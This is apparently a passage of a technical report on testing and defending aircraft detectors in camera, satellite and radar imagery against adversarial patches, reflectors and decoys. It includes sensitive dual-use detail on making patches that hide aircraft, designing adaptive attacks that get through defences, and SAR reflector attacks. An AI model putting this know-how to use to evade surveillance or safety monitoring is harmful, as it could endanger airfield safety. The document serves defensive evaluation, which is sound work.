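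Zero successes do not prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 21 this gives 0.133, so the data do not rule out a success rate of 13% at the 95% confidence level.

The team compares this bound with a simulated near-nadir rate of 0.121, which lies just inside it. If the true rate were 0.121, 21 failures in a row would happen 6.7% of the time. The trial therefore can't show that the decal works worse in print than in simulation.

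However, 0.121 may not be the right figure for comparison. The result tables give 0.289 for the segmentation network SegFormer-B0 within 10 degrees of the nadir, and 0.051 for RetinaNet, which the physical test used, over all angles. At a rate of 0.051, 21 failures in a row would happen a third of the time even if the decal worked as well in print as in simulation, so the physical test could easily have missed an effect that small.

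The formula also assumes 21 independent trials, but the pictures show two vehicles in seven poses. Pictures of the same vehicle in the same pose will tend to succeed or fail together, so the bound depends heavily on what counts as one trial.

| What counts as one trial | n | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair of photographs | 21 | 0.13 |
| Each pose | 7 | 0.35 |
| Each vehicle | 2 | 0.78 |

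The decal lowered RetinaNet's confidence by 0.024 on average, but one pose accounts for nearly all of that drop. Confidence fell by 0.150 in that pose and by no more than 0.011 in any other.

The decal also succeeded once outside the counted range. The three excluded pairs corresponded to heights below 19 metres. The detector found the bare vehicle in two of them, and in one of those the decal cut the score from 0.570 to 0.356. The researchers state that they excluded this pair because of its height. Including these two pairs would give one success in 23 and, if all the pairs were independent, raise the upper bound to about 0.19.

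Shrestha and colleagues warn against using their bound for full-size vehicles outdoors. They estimate that distinguishing a rate of 0.121 from zero would take on the order of a hundred usable pairs. A safety claim may need many more.

### A trial protocol for aircraft

The failures above suggest what a better trial should include. The running example is the apron camera from the threat model, viewing a 2-metre printed panel on the side of a van. The panel is about 44 pixels wide in the image.

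The tester should print the panel only if the pattern works in a simulated test at its real size of 44 pixels, with the blur and compression of the actual camera. Otherwise, a detector may seem robust only because the attack was poorly optimised. When Shrestha and colleagues first attacked a segmentation network based on Swin Transformer, the success rate was 0.005, hardly above the control's 0.003. After they repaired the optimisation, it rose to 0.059. If they had printed the original decal, they would have learned nothing about the effects of printing or distance from its failure outdoors.

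The tester should print the shuffled and average-colour controls from the simulated tests with the same printer and on the same material as the adversarial panel. The tester should also print a colour chart and photograph it at the site. A matte surface helps because a glossy panel can reflect the sun and appear partly white, which would invalidate the test of the pattern.

At each position, the camera stays in place and takes a matched set of photographs of the aircraft and van, first with no panel and then with each panel, within a few minutes. The sun moves about 15 degrees an hour, so the tester should change the order from one position to the next to avoid always photographing the adversarial panel in the latest light. Locking the camera's exposure prevents a bright panel from darkening the rest of the picture.

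The test should include a variety of aircraft, because a thousand frames of one parked airliner are mainly one observation. Different aircraft types, paint schemes, stands and headings provide more information than longer videos. If the same aircraft appears at several positions, the analysis should group those results, as in the table of upper bounds above.

**Testers should record distance in two ways.** The distance from the camera determines the pattern's size in pixels. If the van parks 165 metres from the camera instead of 150, its panel shrinks by 9% in the image, close to the 10.5% change that removed the effect of a digital patch in the RAND tests. The tester can measure the distance with a laser or satellite positioning and check it against an object of known length in the picture. In the die-cast trial, the team needed a second method because somebody had reassembled the frame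 of reference markers incorrectly. The frame should have been square but was 0.55 times as wide as it was high, so the team had to work out the distances from the length of the model vehicles. The log should also include viewing angle, sun direction, cloud, wind and camera settings.

Before filming starts, the test plan should specify the detector version, the confidence threshold, what counts as a miss and which frames the tester will exclude. For a runway or apron monitor, the main result should be the longest run of consecutive misses in each encounter, reported alongside the share of missed aircraft and the average confidence.

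Suppose the sets come from 40 positions, each with a different aircraft, and the detector finds 38 of the aircraft with no panel in view. Of those 38, it misses 11 with the adversarial panel and 3 with the shuffled one. Net attack success is then 11/38 − 3/38, or 0.21.

The matched sets also show whether chance could explain the difference. Suppose the detector misses two aircraft with both panels, nine with only the adversarial panel and one with only the shuffled panel. Only the ten aircraft missed with one panel but not the other help to answer the question. If the arrangement of the pattern made no difference, each of the ten would be equally likely to have been missed with either panel. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to one would then be 2 × (10 + 1) / 1,024, or 2.1%, so the arrangement probably matters. Adding more frames from the same 40 positions would lower this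 percentage without strengthening the evidence.

A trial for satellite monitoring needs one more stage. The tester can photograph the aircraft and a ground pattern from a drone at a GSD of 0.05 metres, then average blocks of six by six pixels to produce an image at 0.3 metres. This is a cheap way to reject patterns too fine to work at that resolution, but it omits the effects of the atmosphere and the supplier's processing. If a pattern still works after averaging, the tester can leave it in place for a satellite pass and order the image through the normal supplier. The controls should be beside similar aircraft in the same scene, because the next pass may have different light and a different viewing angle.

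Cost and permission will limit outdoor tests. Du and colleagues could not test every combination of car, light and movement, partly because of staff availability and the need for civil aviation approval. On an airfield, the tester also has to keep loose sheets away from engines. A realistic first trial would use a parked aircraft on a closed stand, weighted panels, and a count of every item before and after.

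## Choosing and testing defences inside the detector

If a test shows that a pattern hides aircraft, the developer can retrain the detector to resist it, find the pattern and erase it from images, filter every image before detection, or run the detector on many partly covered copies of each image. Each defence requires labelled data or computing time, or lowers recall on ordinary images. Each also needs testing against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, because stopping old patterns is weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

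Before adopting a defence, the developer should try lowering the detector's confidence threshold. Suppose a defence recovers 10 of 20 hidden aircraft but raises false alarms from one a day to three. If the undefended detector gives the same results at a threshold of 0.35 instead of 0.5, the defence offers no benefit. Comparisons are therefore fair only at equal false-alarm rates.

### Adversarial training and the shortage of labels

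Ordinary training adjusts a detector's parameters to reduce its error on labelled images. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for an image, y for its labels, L for the loss and δ for the attacker's change, which must stay within a permitted set Δ. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images, usually with a few steps of PGD, and then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images.

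Suppose a box's raw score is the sum of two cues. The outline of the wings contributes 2, and an attacker can lower that by at most 0.5. A faint texture contributes 3, and the attacker can turn it into −3. A detector that uses both cues has a confidence of 0.99 on the clean image and 0.18 under attack. One that uses only the outline has a confidence of 0.88 on the clean image and 0.82 under attack. Adversarial training pushes the detector towards relying on the outline, so it resists the attack better but loses some confidence on clean images, where the texture is a useful cue.

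Adversarial training does not slow the finished detector, but it takes much longer than ordinary training. Ten attack steps per batch add ten passes through the network, so an 8-hour run takes about 88 hours. Patches are even harder to include, since Adhikari and colleagues needed about 30 hours to compute one. Developers can shorten the attack or reuse a pool of patches, but the detector may then learn to resist only the attacks used in training.

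Adversarial training also needs far more labelled images than ordinary training. With too few, the detector learns to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones, which is called robust overfitting. *ARMOR* compares CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, with aerial detection datasets of hundreds to tens of thousands of images at 320 to 640 pixels. An aerial detector therefore has fewer examples to learn from, even though an attacker can change up to 400 times as many pixels in each image.

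Raw aerial footage is plentiful, but labels are scarce because each site has its own camera height, angle and light, and somebody has to draw the boxes by hand. In the ARMOR team's low-data tests, adversarial training was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting. The ARMOR paper also cites an earlier adversarially trained detector whose mAP on clean images fell by 36%.

Aerial images often contain many objects of one class and few of another, which can leave the rare class unprotected. Suppose a tile holds 38 cars and two aircraft. Averaging the training loss over all objects gives the aircraft 5% of the weight, while averaging within each class first gives them 50%. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* is an early method that balances classes in this way. It computes one perturbation that attacks every object in the image together.

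Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, extend the idea to the detector's predictions of class, box and confidence. They choose training attacks that raise the loss across these tasks, and add a class-aware term to balance robustness between categories. They report substantial gains in mAP under PGD on DIOR and on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. They also report high accuracy on clean images.

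For an airport, those gains need checking on aircraft alone and against patches. DIOR has 20 categories, so mAP can rise a good deal while detection of aircraft improves little. Resistance to PGD may not extend to patches, because training with small changes to every pixel never exposes the detector to a square of arbitrary colours. Even against pixel attacks, adversarially trained detectors of satellite images have usually remained far less accurate than they are on clean images.

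### Masked backgrounds and random patches

*ARMOR* replaces the compute-heavy attack inside the training loop with two steps that take little compute and need only the existing box labels. After ordinary fine-tuning on images from the site, the training program blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and pastes a square of random pixels in the middle of each object. A final phase mixes the original backgrounds back in, because otherwise the detector would learn to label anything that isn't black as a car.

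The street, the attack method and the main detector, YOLOv3, come from the 2021 trial by Du and colleagues. The later study used 780 images for fine-tuning and 63 for testing, all from one fixed camera above the street. It also included tests on drone images of a car park and on a much smaller detector, YOLOv11n. The table gives the average detection confidence for the cars.

| Test | Undefended | Fine-tuned only | *ARMOR* |
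|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, patch computed on the undefended detector | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, patch computed with knowledge of the defence | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Street, printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Drone, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Drone, patch computed with knowledge of the defence | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv11n, no patch | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
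| YOLOv11n, patch computed on YOLOv3 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

On the street, the method lowers clean confidence by 0.04 compared with fine-tuning alone, and AP without a patch stays at 1.00. It needs no extra labels and does not increase the running time.

An average score of 0.62 still leaves many cars undetected at a threshold of 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.20, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about 27% of them fall below the threshold. The team also tried changing five settings of the attack. Starting the patch from random colours instead of an existing patch lowered the average to 0.48. Three other changes also strengthened the attack, so combining them might strengthen it further. The 0.62 average is therefore too high to use in a safety argument.

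Most of the protection comes from removing the background. Under the defence-aware patch, random patches in training raised the average from 0.14 to 0.25, and masking raised it to 0.59. This is promising for aircraft, because a patch on the ground beside an aircraft can hide it. When the patches lay around the cars, ARMOR's average was 0.78, compared with 0.21 to 0.66 for the other defences, but those patches were computed without knowledge of ARMOR.

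Aircraft detectors might benefit less from the same masking. A car fills most of its bounding box, but a Boeing 737 seen from above fills only about a fifth of its 36-by-40-metre box. Blacking out everything outside the box would still leave mostly concrete inside it. A developer could mask around the aircraft's outline instead, but that would need new labels or an automatic segmentation tool.

ARMOR can also do worse than plain fine-tuning when objects look different from those in training. In a trial with palm-sized model cars blurred by motion, confidence on clean images was 0.65 with ARMOR and 0.95 with fine-tuning alone. An aircraft landing in front of a runway camera may also be blurred, so the training images should include moving aircraft.

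### Finding a patch and erasing it

A computed patch usually has denser and more varied colours than the concrete, grass or painted metal around it. Entropy is one way to measure this. For the brightness levels in a small window,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels at level i. A window of concrete spread evenly over 4 levels has an entropy of 2 bits, and a window of patch spread evenly over 64 levels has 6 bits. A defence could flag every window above 5 bits, paint over it and run the detector on the result. Jedi, one of the published methods that *ARMOR* reviews, uses entropy. Another, PAD, looks for regions that share little information with their surroundings and change unusually under compression.

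Attackers already make patches smoother so they survive printing and blur, which also makes them harder to find this way. In one street image from the ARMOR tests, PAD found only one of two patches. The detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had covered, probably because the cover also hid part of the roof.

Airfields also contain many busy textures that are not attacks, such as registration letters, airline logos, stand markings and baggage carts. Suppose a filter wrongly erases part of 2% of ordinary aircraft and the detector then misses half of those. If one aircraft in 100,000 carries an adversarial patch, the filter causes about 1,000 new misses for every attack it might stop. There should therefore be a separate test set for aircraft with special liveries.

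A safer design runs the detector on both the original image and the erased one and reports aircraft found in either, so erasing can add detections but never remove them. The design doubles the computing time and adds some false alarms.

Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tested whether a second detector could learn to recognise patches. Van Etten pasted ten published patches, including some of the aircraft patches by Adhikari and colleagues, onto 1,667 RarePlanes tiles and trained a detector to find them. The size and position of each patch varied at random, according to Van Etten's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*. The patch detector had an F1 score of 0.999 on 1,029 test images.

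The same ten patches appeared in training and testing, so this experiment tested recognition of known patterns. A harder experiment used drone images of buses, cars, trucks and vans. Van Etten computed 24 patches, trained a patch detector on ten and tested it on all 24. The detector averaged an F1 of 0.75 on the ten known patches and 0.73 on twelve of the new ones, but scored 0.13 and 0.12 on the other two, both black and white. One of those two also hid vehicles better than any other patch, cutting the vehicle detector's mean F1 from 0.55 to 0.25.

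Van Etten suspects that the two patches were hard to find because they lacked colour. That may be only part of the reason, because two of the ten training patches also have "gray" in their names, and the patch detector scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on other new patches with that label. The detector missed the two patches even though nobody had designed them to evade it, so a patch detector is better suited to flagging suspicious images for an analyst than to certifying that an image is free of patches.

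### Smoothing, resizing and compression

A smoothing filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which weakens both fine adversarial patterns and fine detail in the aircraft. A filter that averages three adjacent pixels along a row shrinks a pixel attack that alternates between +4 and −4 grey levels to about 1.3 levels, but a change of +4 across ten adjacent pixels keeps its full strength except at the ends. The same filter reduces the contrast between a one-pixel-wide wing and the concrete from 60 grey levels to 20.

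Such a filter removes little detail from an airliner, but a light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan is only 14 pixels across at a GSD of 0.8 metres, and its wing is about two pixels from front to back. The tester should therefore measure recall on the smallest aircraft separately, since an average over all sizes could hide a drop in their recall.

Shrinking an image also averages its pixels. Any resizing changes the size at which a pattern reaches the network, which is probably why resizing by about 10% defeated a patch in the RAND tests. This gives little protection if the service always resizes by the same factor, because an attacker can design the patch for that factor. If the factor is random, the attacker has to design the patch for a range of sizes, as *The Vanishing-Truth Patch* already does.

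JPEG compression discards fine detail too. In the *ARMOR* tests, a compression defence called SHIELD worked well against random patches, but with the smoother adversarial patch, detection confidence for the cars was about as low as without SHIELD.

Purification, a more elaborate kind of filter, uses a trained model to rebuild a clean version of the image. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes such methods from the European project GuardAI. The model could remove a small aircraft from the image or create one, so tests need images of both occupied and empty aircraft stands.

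### A guarantee from covering half the image

Certified robustness is a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, which is stronger evidence than the failure of every attack tried so far. The first certified defence against patches that hide objects was *DetectorGuard* (2021), which combines an ordinary detector with a provably robust image classifier and raises an alert when the two disagree. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) obtained stronger guarantees by covering parts of the image.

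The method draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and blacks out each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 partly covered copies. An ordinary detector runs on the original and all the copies. If a patch lies entirely on one side of some line, at least one copy contains none of it, and the attacker can't affect what the detector finds in that copy. The method then drops any box from a covered copy if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the original image, and merges the remaining boxes.

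That last step could give the attacker an opening, because a false box in the original image might cause the program to drop a good box from a covered copy. The certification therefore assumes the worst. A box from a patch-free copy counts only if

(0.6 × area of the box − area of the box that lies outside the object) / area of the object > T

Suppose an aircraft's true box covers 10,000 pixels, and the detector finds a box of 6,000 pixels in a patch-free copy, 500 of them outside the true box. The left side is (3,600 − 500) / 10,000, or 0.31. The final list will therefore include a box that covers more than 31% of the true box, whatever the attacker does.

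Each guarantee applies to one labelled object in one test image. For any single patch of a given size and shape, placed anywhere in a given zone and in any colours, the output will contain a box of the right class that covers more than a fraction T of the object. Certified recall is the share of labelled objects with this guarantee. The true boxes are unknown in service, so certified recall describes what to expect on similar images but does not certify each new detection.

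The main results use a square patch covering 1% of the image and T = 0, so a box that touches only a corner of the object counts as detecting it. The table gives certified recall with the YOLOR detector on two collections of everyday photographs. "Far" means the patch is more than a tenth of the image's width and height away from the object, and "over" means it overlaps the object's box.

| Patch position | VOC, masking | VOC, *DetectorGuard* | COCO, masking | COCO, *DetectorGuard* |
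|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 58.9% | 32.7% | 41.5% | 13.7% |
| Close | 46.7% | 25.1% | 28.8% | 8.0% |
| Over | 18.0% | 12.0% | 15.5% | 3.0% |
| For comparison, ordinary recall without a patch | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

On VOC, the detector normally finds 80 objects in 100, and masking guarantees that it will still find 18 of them with a patch on the object. Masking lowers clean accuracy only slightly, by 1.4 points of AP on VOC and 1.0 on COCO.

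Small objects weaken the guarantee because a patch can cover them completely. In COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the 1% patch. On a 1,024-pixel satellite tile, a 1% patch is 102 pixels wide, or 31 metres at a GSD of 0.3 metres, so it would cover a light aircraft and most of a 737. Few attackers could lay out a sheet that size, so a tester should certify for the patch size in the threat model. A 6-metre sheet, for example, covers about 0.04% of the tile.

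Even with a small patch, the lines may be too far apart for a small aircraft. Thirty lines across 1,024 pixels are 33 pixels apart, and a light aircraft is about 37 pixels wide. Only one or two vertical lines cross it, so covering the patch may also cover half the aircraft. More lines would help, but each one adds two passes through the detector.

The apron camera from the threat model is a much better case, because a 2-metre panel is about 44 pixels wide in its images and an airliner seen from the side is roughly 800. At least one copy would cover the panel and leave most of the aircraft visible. No one appears to have published certified recall for aircraft in aerial images, so an operator would have to measure it.

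The guarantee assumes one patch, so it doesn't cover the four coloured squares that *ColorFD* puts on each aircraft unless the tester certifies for a single rectangle large enough to contain all four. Xiang and colleagues tried a version for two patches of 0.5% each on 200 VOC images. Certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object but 5.1% for patches over it. The guarantee also covers only attacks that hide objects, so an attacker can still make the detector report aircraft that aren't there.

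At 50 milliseconds per pass, 121 passes take about 6 seconds. A satellite scene of 1,200 tiles would then take two hours instead of one minute, which may be acceptable if an analyst has a day to review it. For live video, Xiang and colleagues cut the time to 40 milliseconds per image by using ten lines in each direction, eight graphics processors and images shrunk to 640 pixels. Certified recall for far patches hardly changed, but shrinking a high-resolution camera frame to that size would erase distant aircraft.

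### A guarantee from adding noise

Randomised smoothing is designed for small changes spread over the image. The program makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and takes the median score for each object. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has a total size of at most r, then

median score under attack ≥ the score at percentile Φ(−r/σ) without the attack

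The total size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and r and σ both 0.25, Φ(−r/σ) is Φ(−1), or about 16%. If at least 84% of the noisy copies give an aircraft a score above 0.5, no change within the limit can lower the median score below 0.5. The program estimates the percentile from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated statistical confidence.

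The limit is very tight for a large image. A change with a total size of 0.25, spread evenly over the three million values in a 1,024-pixel colour tile, alters each value by about 0.04 grey levels. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each value by half its full range has a total size of 17, about 70 times the limit. Smoothing therefore gives no guarantee against a realistic patch.

The noise itself also harms detection. A σ of 0.25 is 64 grey levels. Gaussian noise was among the most harmful corruptions in the tests by He and colleagues. In the *ARMOR* tests, smoothing was the only defence that did badly even against a patch of random pixels, with an average confidence of 0.46. Smoothing can also need thousands of passes per image, and 2,000 passes at 50 milliseconds each take 100 seconds.

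### Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence

An adaptive attack treats the defence as part of the detector. If the service runs a patch detector, the attacker adds its score to the loss:

L = L_obj + γ × L_find

L_obj is the aircraft's score, L_find is the patch detector's score for the patch, and γ sets the balance between them. If the service resizes images at random, the attacker averages the loss over many random sizes. If it compresses them, the attacker can ignore the compression when computing the gradient, as in the pixel tests.

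*ARMOR* cites a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that broke image-classifier defences such as JPEG compression and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small pieces of clean ones. The paper used attacks designed to get through these defences. The defences had looked strong because they removed much of the effect of earlier attacks, which were computed on the classifier alone, but they had not made the classifier itself any less fragile.

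ARMOR's comparison is incomplete in a similar way. It tested PAD, SHIELD and randomised smoothing with a patch computed on the fine-tuned detector behind the defence, not through the defence itself. Average confidence in the cars was already between 0.14 and 0.30, and a fully adaptive attack could lower it further, so these defences may be even weaker than the paper suggests.

A sound test computes patches against the complete pipeline, including every filter and threshold, repeats the attack from several starting patterns, and reports the lowest recall. Results for an old patch, a patch computed on the undefended detector and a control patch help to explain that result. As with pixel attacks, an adaptive patch that does less damage than an old one suggests that the attack needs repair.

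If the software implements a certified defence correctly, no attack within the stated limits can hide a certified object. Adaptive attacks are still worth running because they can expose software mistakes and show what happens to objects without a certificate.

### What fits on a small onboard computer

A drone's computer has little time for extra passes. If each pass takes 50 milliseconds and the computer has to process five frames a second, it can run the detector four times per frame. That is enough for a patch detector or a resized copy, but not for 120 masks. Robust training suits a drone best because all the extra computation happens before installation. The YOLOv11n detector in the *ARMOR* tests occupies 5 megabytes, compared with 241 for YOLOv3, and still benefited from the training.

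In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust looked for warning signs that need less computation, using a computer board made for drones and robots. They ran a network that outlines ships in satellite images and altered some of the images with FGSM, PGD, noise, blur or brightness changes. For each image they recorded simple statistics such as entropy and compression error, the network's outputs and timings, and the board's temperature, memory use and power. They then tested whether a classifier could use these measurements to tell altered images from normal ones.

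The image statistics contributed most to detecting attacks. The network's outputs and timings helped with some attacks, while the hardware readings were noisy and mostly uninformative. An operator can therefore ignore claims that a processor's power use will reveal an attack, unless the supplier has tested this on the same board. The classifier learned from examples of particular attacks, so, like the In-Q-Tel patch detector, it may miss new kinds.

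During long runs, Bouhlal and Brust saw memory fill up and processing stall, and had to clear the memory after every image. They also alternated normal and altered images so that a warming processor would not bias the comparison. A tester should measure a defence's speed on the drone's actual board after an hour of continuous work, because a short run on a cold board can show a speed that the drone won't reach in flight.

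### Choosing by use and threat

The choices below are for an operator who has already compared each defence with lowering the detector's threshold. "Robust training" means fine-tuning on the site's own images with patches and masked backgrounds.

| Use | Main threat | Start with | Consider adding | Poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway camera | Printed panel near the runway | Robust training that includes moving aircraft | Masking on one frame a second, with several processors | Smoothing, which blurs distant aircraft |
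| Apron camera | Panel on a van beside the aircraft | Robust training | Masking, certified for the panel's real size | Erasing suspicious areas without also checking the original image |
| Satellite monitoring of an airfield whose owner may deceive | Several patches on or around each aircraft | Robust training with patches at their true size in pixels | A patch detector that alerts an analyst | A one-patch guarantee |
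| Satellite images that pass through several companies | Altered pixels | Authenticated delivery from the supplier | Adversarial training against PGD | Patch removal |
| Search for a missing aircraft | Mostly ordinary failures | A low threshold and training on images of wreckage | A second pass at a larger image size | Any filter that removes small details |
| Detector on board a drone | Printed sheet in the scene | Robust training of a small detector | Simple image statistics as a warning | Masking with 120 copies, or randomised smoothing |

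## Checking detections against radar, infrared, transponders and earlier images

A printed panel that hides an airliner from a camera does not affect the airliner's transponder and barely changes its radar echo. Comparing the detector's list of aircraft with another source can therefore reveal an attack that all of the detector's own defences missed. This works only if the attack does not also affect the other source.

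### Two sensors and one cause

Suppose a camera misses 5% of the aircraft on a stand and a radar misses 4%. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same aircraft is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. Now suppose that in 1% of cases something defeats both sensors at once, and that they otherwise fail independently at the same rates. The chance that both miss is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002 = 0.012

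which is six times higher. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. A better radar hardly helps. If it missed only 0.4% of aircraft, the independent figure would fall tenfold, from 0.002 to 0.0002, but the figure with the common cause would fall only from 0.0120 to 0.0102. It makes more sense to look for the shared cause and remove it.

If an attacker's panel hides the aircraft from the camera in every frame, the camera and radar together miss 4% of aircraft, the same as the radar alone. They miss every aircraft if the attacker uses a covering that defeats both sensors.

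A runway monitor should report an aircraft when either sensor detects one, because an attacker then has to defeat both sensors to hide it. This rule makes the false alarm rate nearly the sum of the two sensors' rates. If the monitor instead required both sensors to agree, it would miss 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 8.8% of aircraft even without an attack, and an attacker could hide an aircraft by defeating only the camera.

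Some shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. Spider's Web's *Polski satelita pokazał, co zagłusza komunikację nad Bałtykiem* (2026) reports that jamming from Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave, degrades GPS and communications over the Baltic. Such jamming could make the mapped positions of a drone's camera detections and the position an aircraft broadcasts by radio wrong at the same time, because both rely on GPS. A shared power supply or network link can also make two sources fail together.

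### How a parked aircraft looks to a radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses from a moving satellite or aircraft and combines the echoes into an image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. It works at night and through cloud. The newest satellites from the Finnish company ICEYE resolve details down to 16 centimetres.

A smooth metal wing reflects most of the pulse away from the radar, much like a mirror. The aircraft therefore appears as a few bright points where its shape sends energy back. *SAR2Struct* (2025) attributes these points to the curved fuselage, the edges of the wings and tailfins, and the engines, which act as cavities. Some parts leave almost no trace, according to *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (2026).

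*Physics-Guided Detector for SAR Airplanes* (2024) explains that aircraft are harder to detect in radar images than ships and vehicles, which look more continuous and regular. *MaDiNet* (2024) lists strong echoes from hangars and terminals as another difficulty. Detectors can still do well on clean images. The 2025 journal version of *Physics-Guided Detector for SAR Airplanes* reports an mAP of 90.7% on SAR-AIRcraft-1.0, a public dataset with aircraft type labels.

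SAR is a good check against printed patches because it does not record colour. *SAR-PATT* (2024) points out that changing only the pattern on a surface cannot change the pixels of a SAR image. An attacker has to change how the surface scatters radar waves, for example by altering its material or roughness.

### Altered radar pixels and simulated reflectors

The most detailed recent tests attacked ship detectors and vehicle classifiers, so their results are only a rough guide to how aircraft detectors would perform. The tests also vary in how closely their attacks resemble something an attacker could build.

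Among recent attacks that alter finished radar images, the largest effect comes from *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, which darkens a patch on each ship. On 100 test images, the attack cut the mAP50 of a YOLOv5 detector from 97.9 to 37.2. The share of ships missed rose from 4% to 41%, and false alarms rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image. Older patches did much less damage, but the comparison favours the new patch because the researchers used the labels to place it on the ships and placed the others at random. They suggest that a jammer could produce the same darkening by adding a signal to the radar's echoes, but they did not test this. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) also alters finished images, warping them to exploit classifiers' reliance on the background.

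A corner reflector is easier to build. It consists of three metal plates at right angles, which bounce a radar pulse straight back towards its source. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated small reflectors on and around military ground vehicles, assuming the attacker does not know the radar's viewing direction. They optimised the position and tilt of each reflector, added its computed echo to real SAR images and recorded how often a classifier then misidentified the vehicle.

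| Reflectors | Vehicles misclassified |
|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | 7.4% |
| 3, optimised | 40.7% |
| 4, optimised | 69.1% |
| 8, optimised | 82.2% |

The random reflectors, used as a control, showed that bright points alone do little. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar figure for adding a plain corner reflector, which succeeded 12.2% of the time. Changing the roughness of its surface raised that to 85.6%.

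The plates in the SAIPAS simulation were 30 centimetres wide, the width of one pixel on the ground. A printed pattern of that size would disappear in a satellite photograph, but a reflector can dominate its pixel because it returns so much energy. The resolution limit that protects optical satellites from small patches therefore gives radar much less protection. The reflectors' brightness is uncertain because the dataset has no absolute scale, so the team set their peak at half that of the vehicles' brightest points.

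The word "physical" can be misleading in this field. SAR-PATT reports a fooling rate of up to 97.87% "in the physical world", but this result comes from a ray-tracing simulation. Ruan and colleagues use the term "pseudo-physical" for methods that model radar scattering but still alter only the finished image. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system. The evidence is therefore weaker than for printed patches, which have had a few outdoor trials.

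Getting a vehicle misclassified is also easier than hiding an aircraft. Reflectors mostly add bright points and leave the existing ones in place, so they seem better suited to changing an aircraft's apparent type or creating a false aircraft. Hiding an aircraft would probably take absorbent material or a jammer.

One defence estimates how uncertain the classifier is about each image. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), this method flagged more than 80% of adversarial images of military vehicles and fewer than 20% of clean ones. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, a false-alarm rate just under 20% would produce nearly 200 false alarms for each attack. An analyst could use the method to decide which images to examine first, but not to reject images automatically.

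### The radar decoys reported in September 2026

Radar satellites are now important enough in the war in Ukraine to be worth deceiving. Ukrainian military intelligence collected 4,173 images of Russian targets, including 370 of airfields, in nearly two years of using ICEYE's satellites, according to Soha's *Ukraine phanh phui hình ảnh cơ sở quân sự Nga*. FPRI's *Taking LEO off the Board* (2026) describes Russian analysts as highly alarmed by commercial SAR because it undermines Russia's traditional reliance on camouflage.

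Intelligence Online's *Le renseignement militaire ukrainien sollicite Iceye face aux nouveaux leurres radar russes* (24 September 2026) reported that Ukrainian military intelligence was seeing more false positives in SAR images of high-value targets. The report attributes the rise to a new generation of Russian decoys. Ukraine turned to ICEYE to discuss ways of acquiring the images that might help it adapt. The Russian company Rusbal now makes inflatable decoys with a cover treated to give a credible radar signature.

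It is unclear how large the rise was, whether software or analysts made the errors, and whether any of the decoys were aircraft. No independent source has confirmed the attribution. The account is good evidence that radar decoys are a practical concern, but it gives no success rate to use in a safety argument.

Rusbal has long offered inflatable aircraft, and an old Moscow Times report, *Army Considers Inflatable Tanks and Planes*, describes its life-size copies of the Su-27 and MiG-31 fighters. The company said they were extremely hard to tell from real aircraft by radar or satellite, which is a manufacturer's claim rather than a test result. If this is true, the same decoy would look like a real aircraft in both optical and SAR images, so agreement between them would not confirm the detection. An analyst would need a third source, such as a thermal image taken soon after the supposed aircraft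 had landed.

### What paint and paper do to a thermal image

Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off. The power emitted per square metre is

j = ε × σ × T⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε is the emissivity, a property of the material between 0 and 1. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, use an emissivity of about 0.15 for polished aluminium and 0.90 for industrial ceramics. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), the aluminium emits 69 watts per square metre and the ceramic 413, so the aluminium looks much colder even though both have the same temperature.

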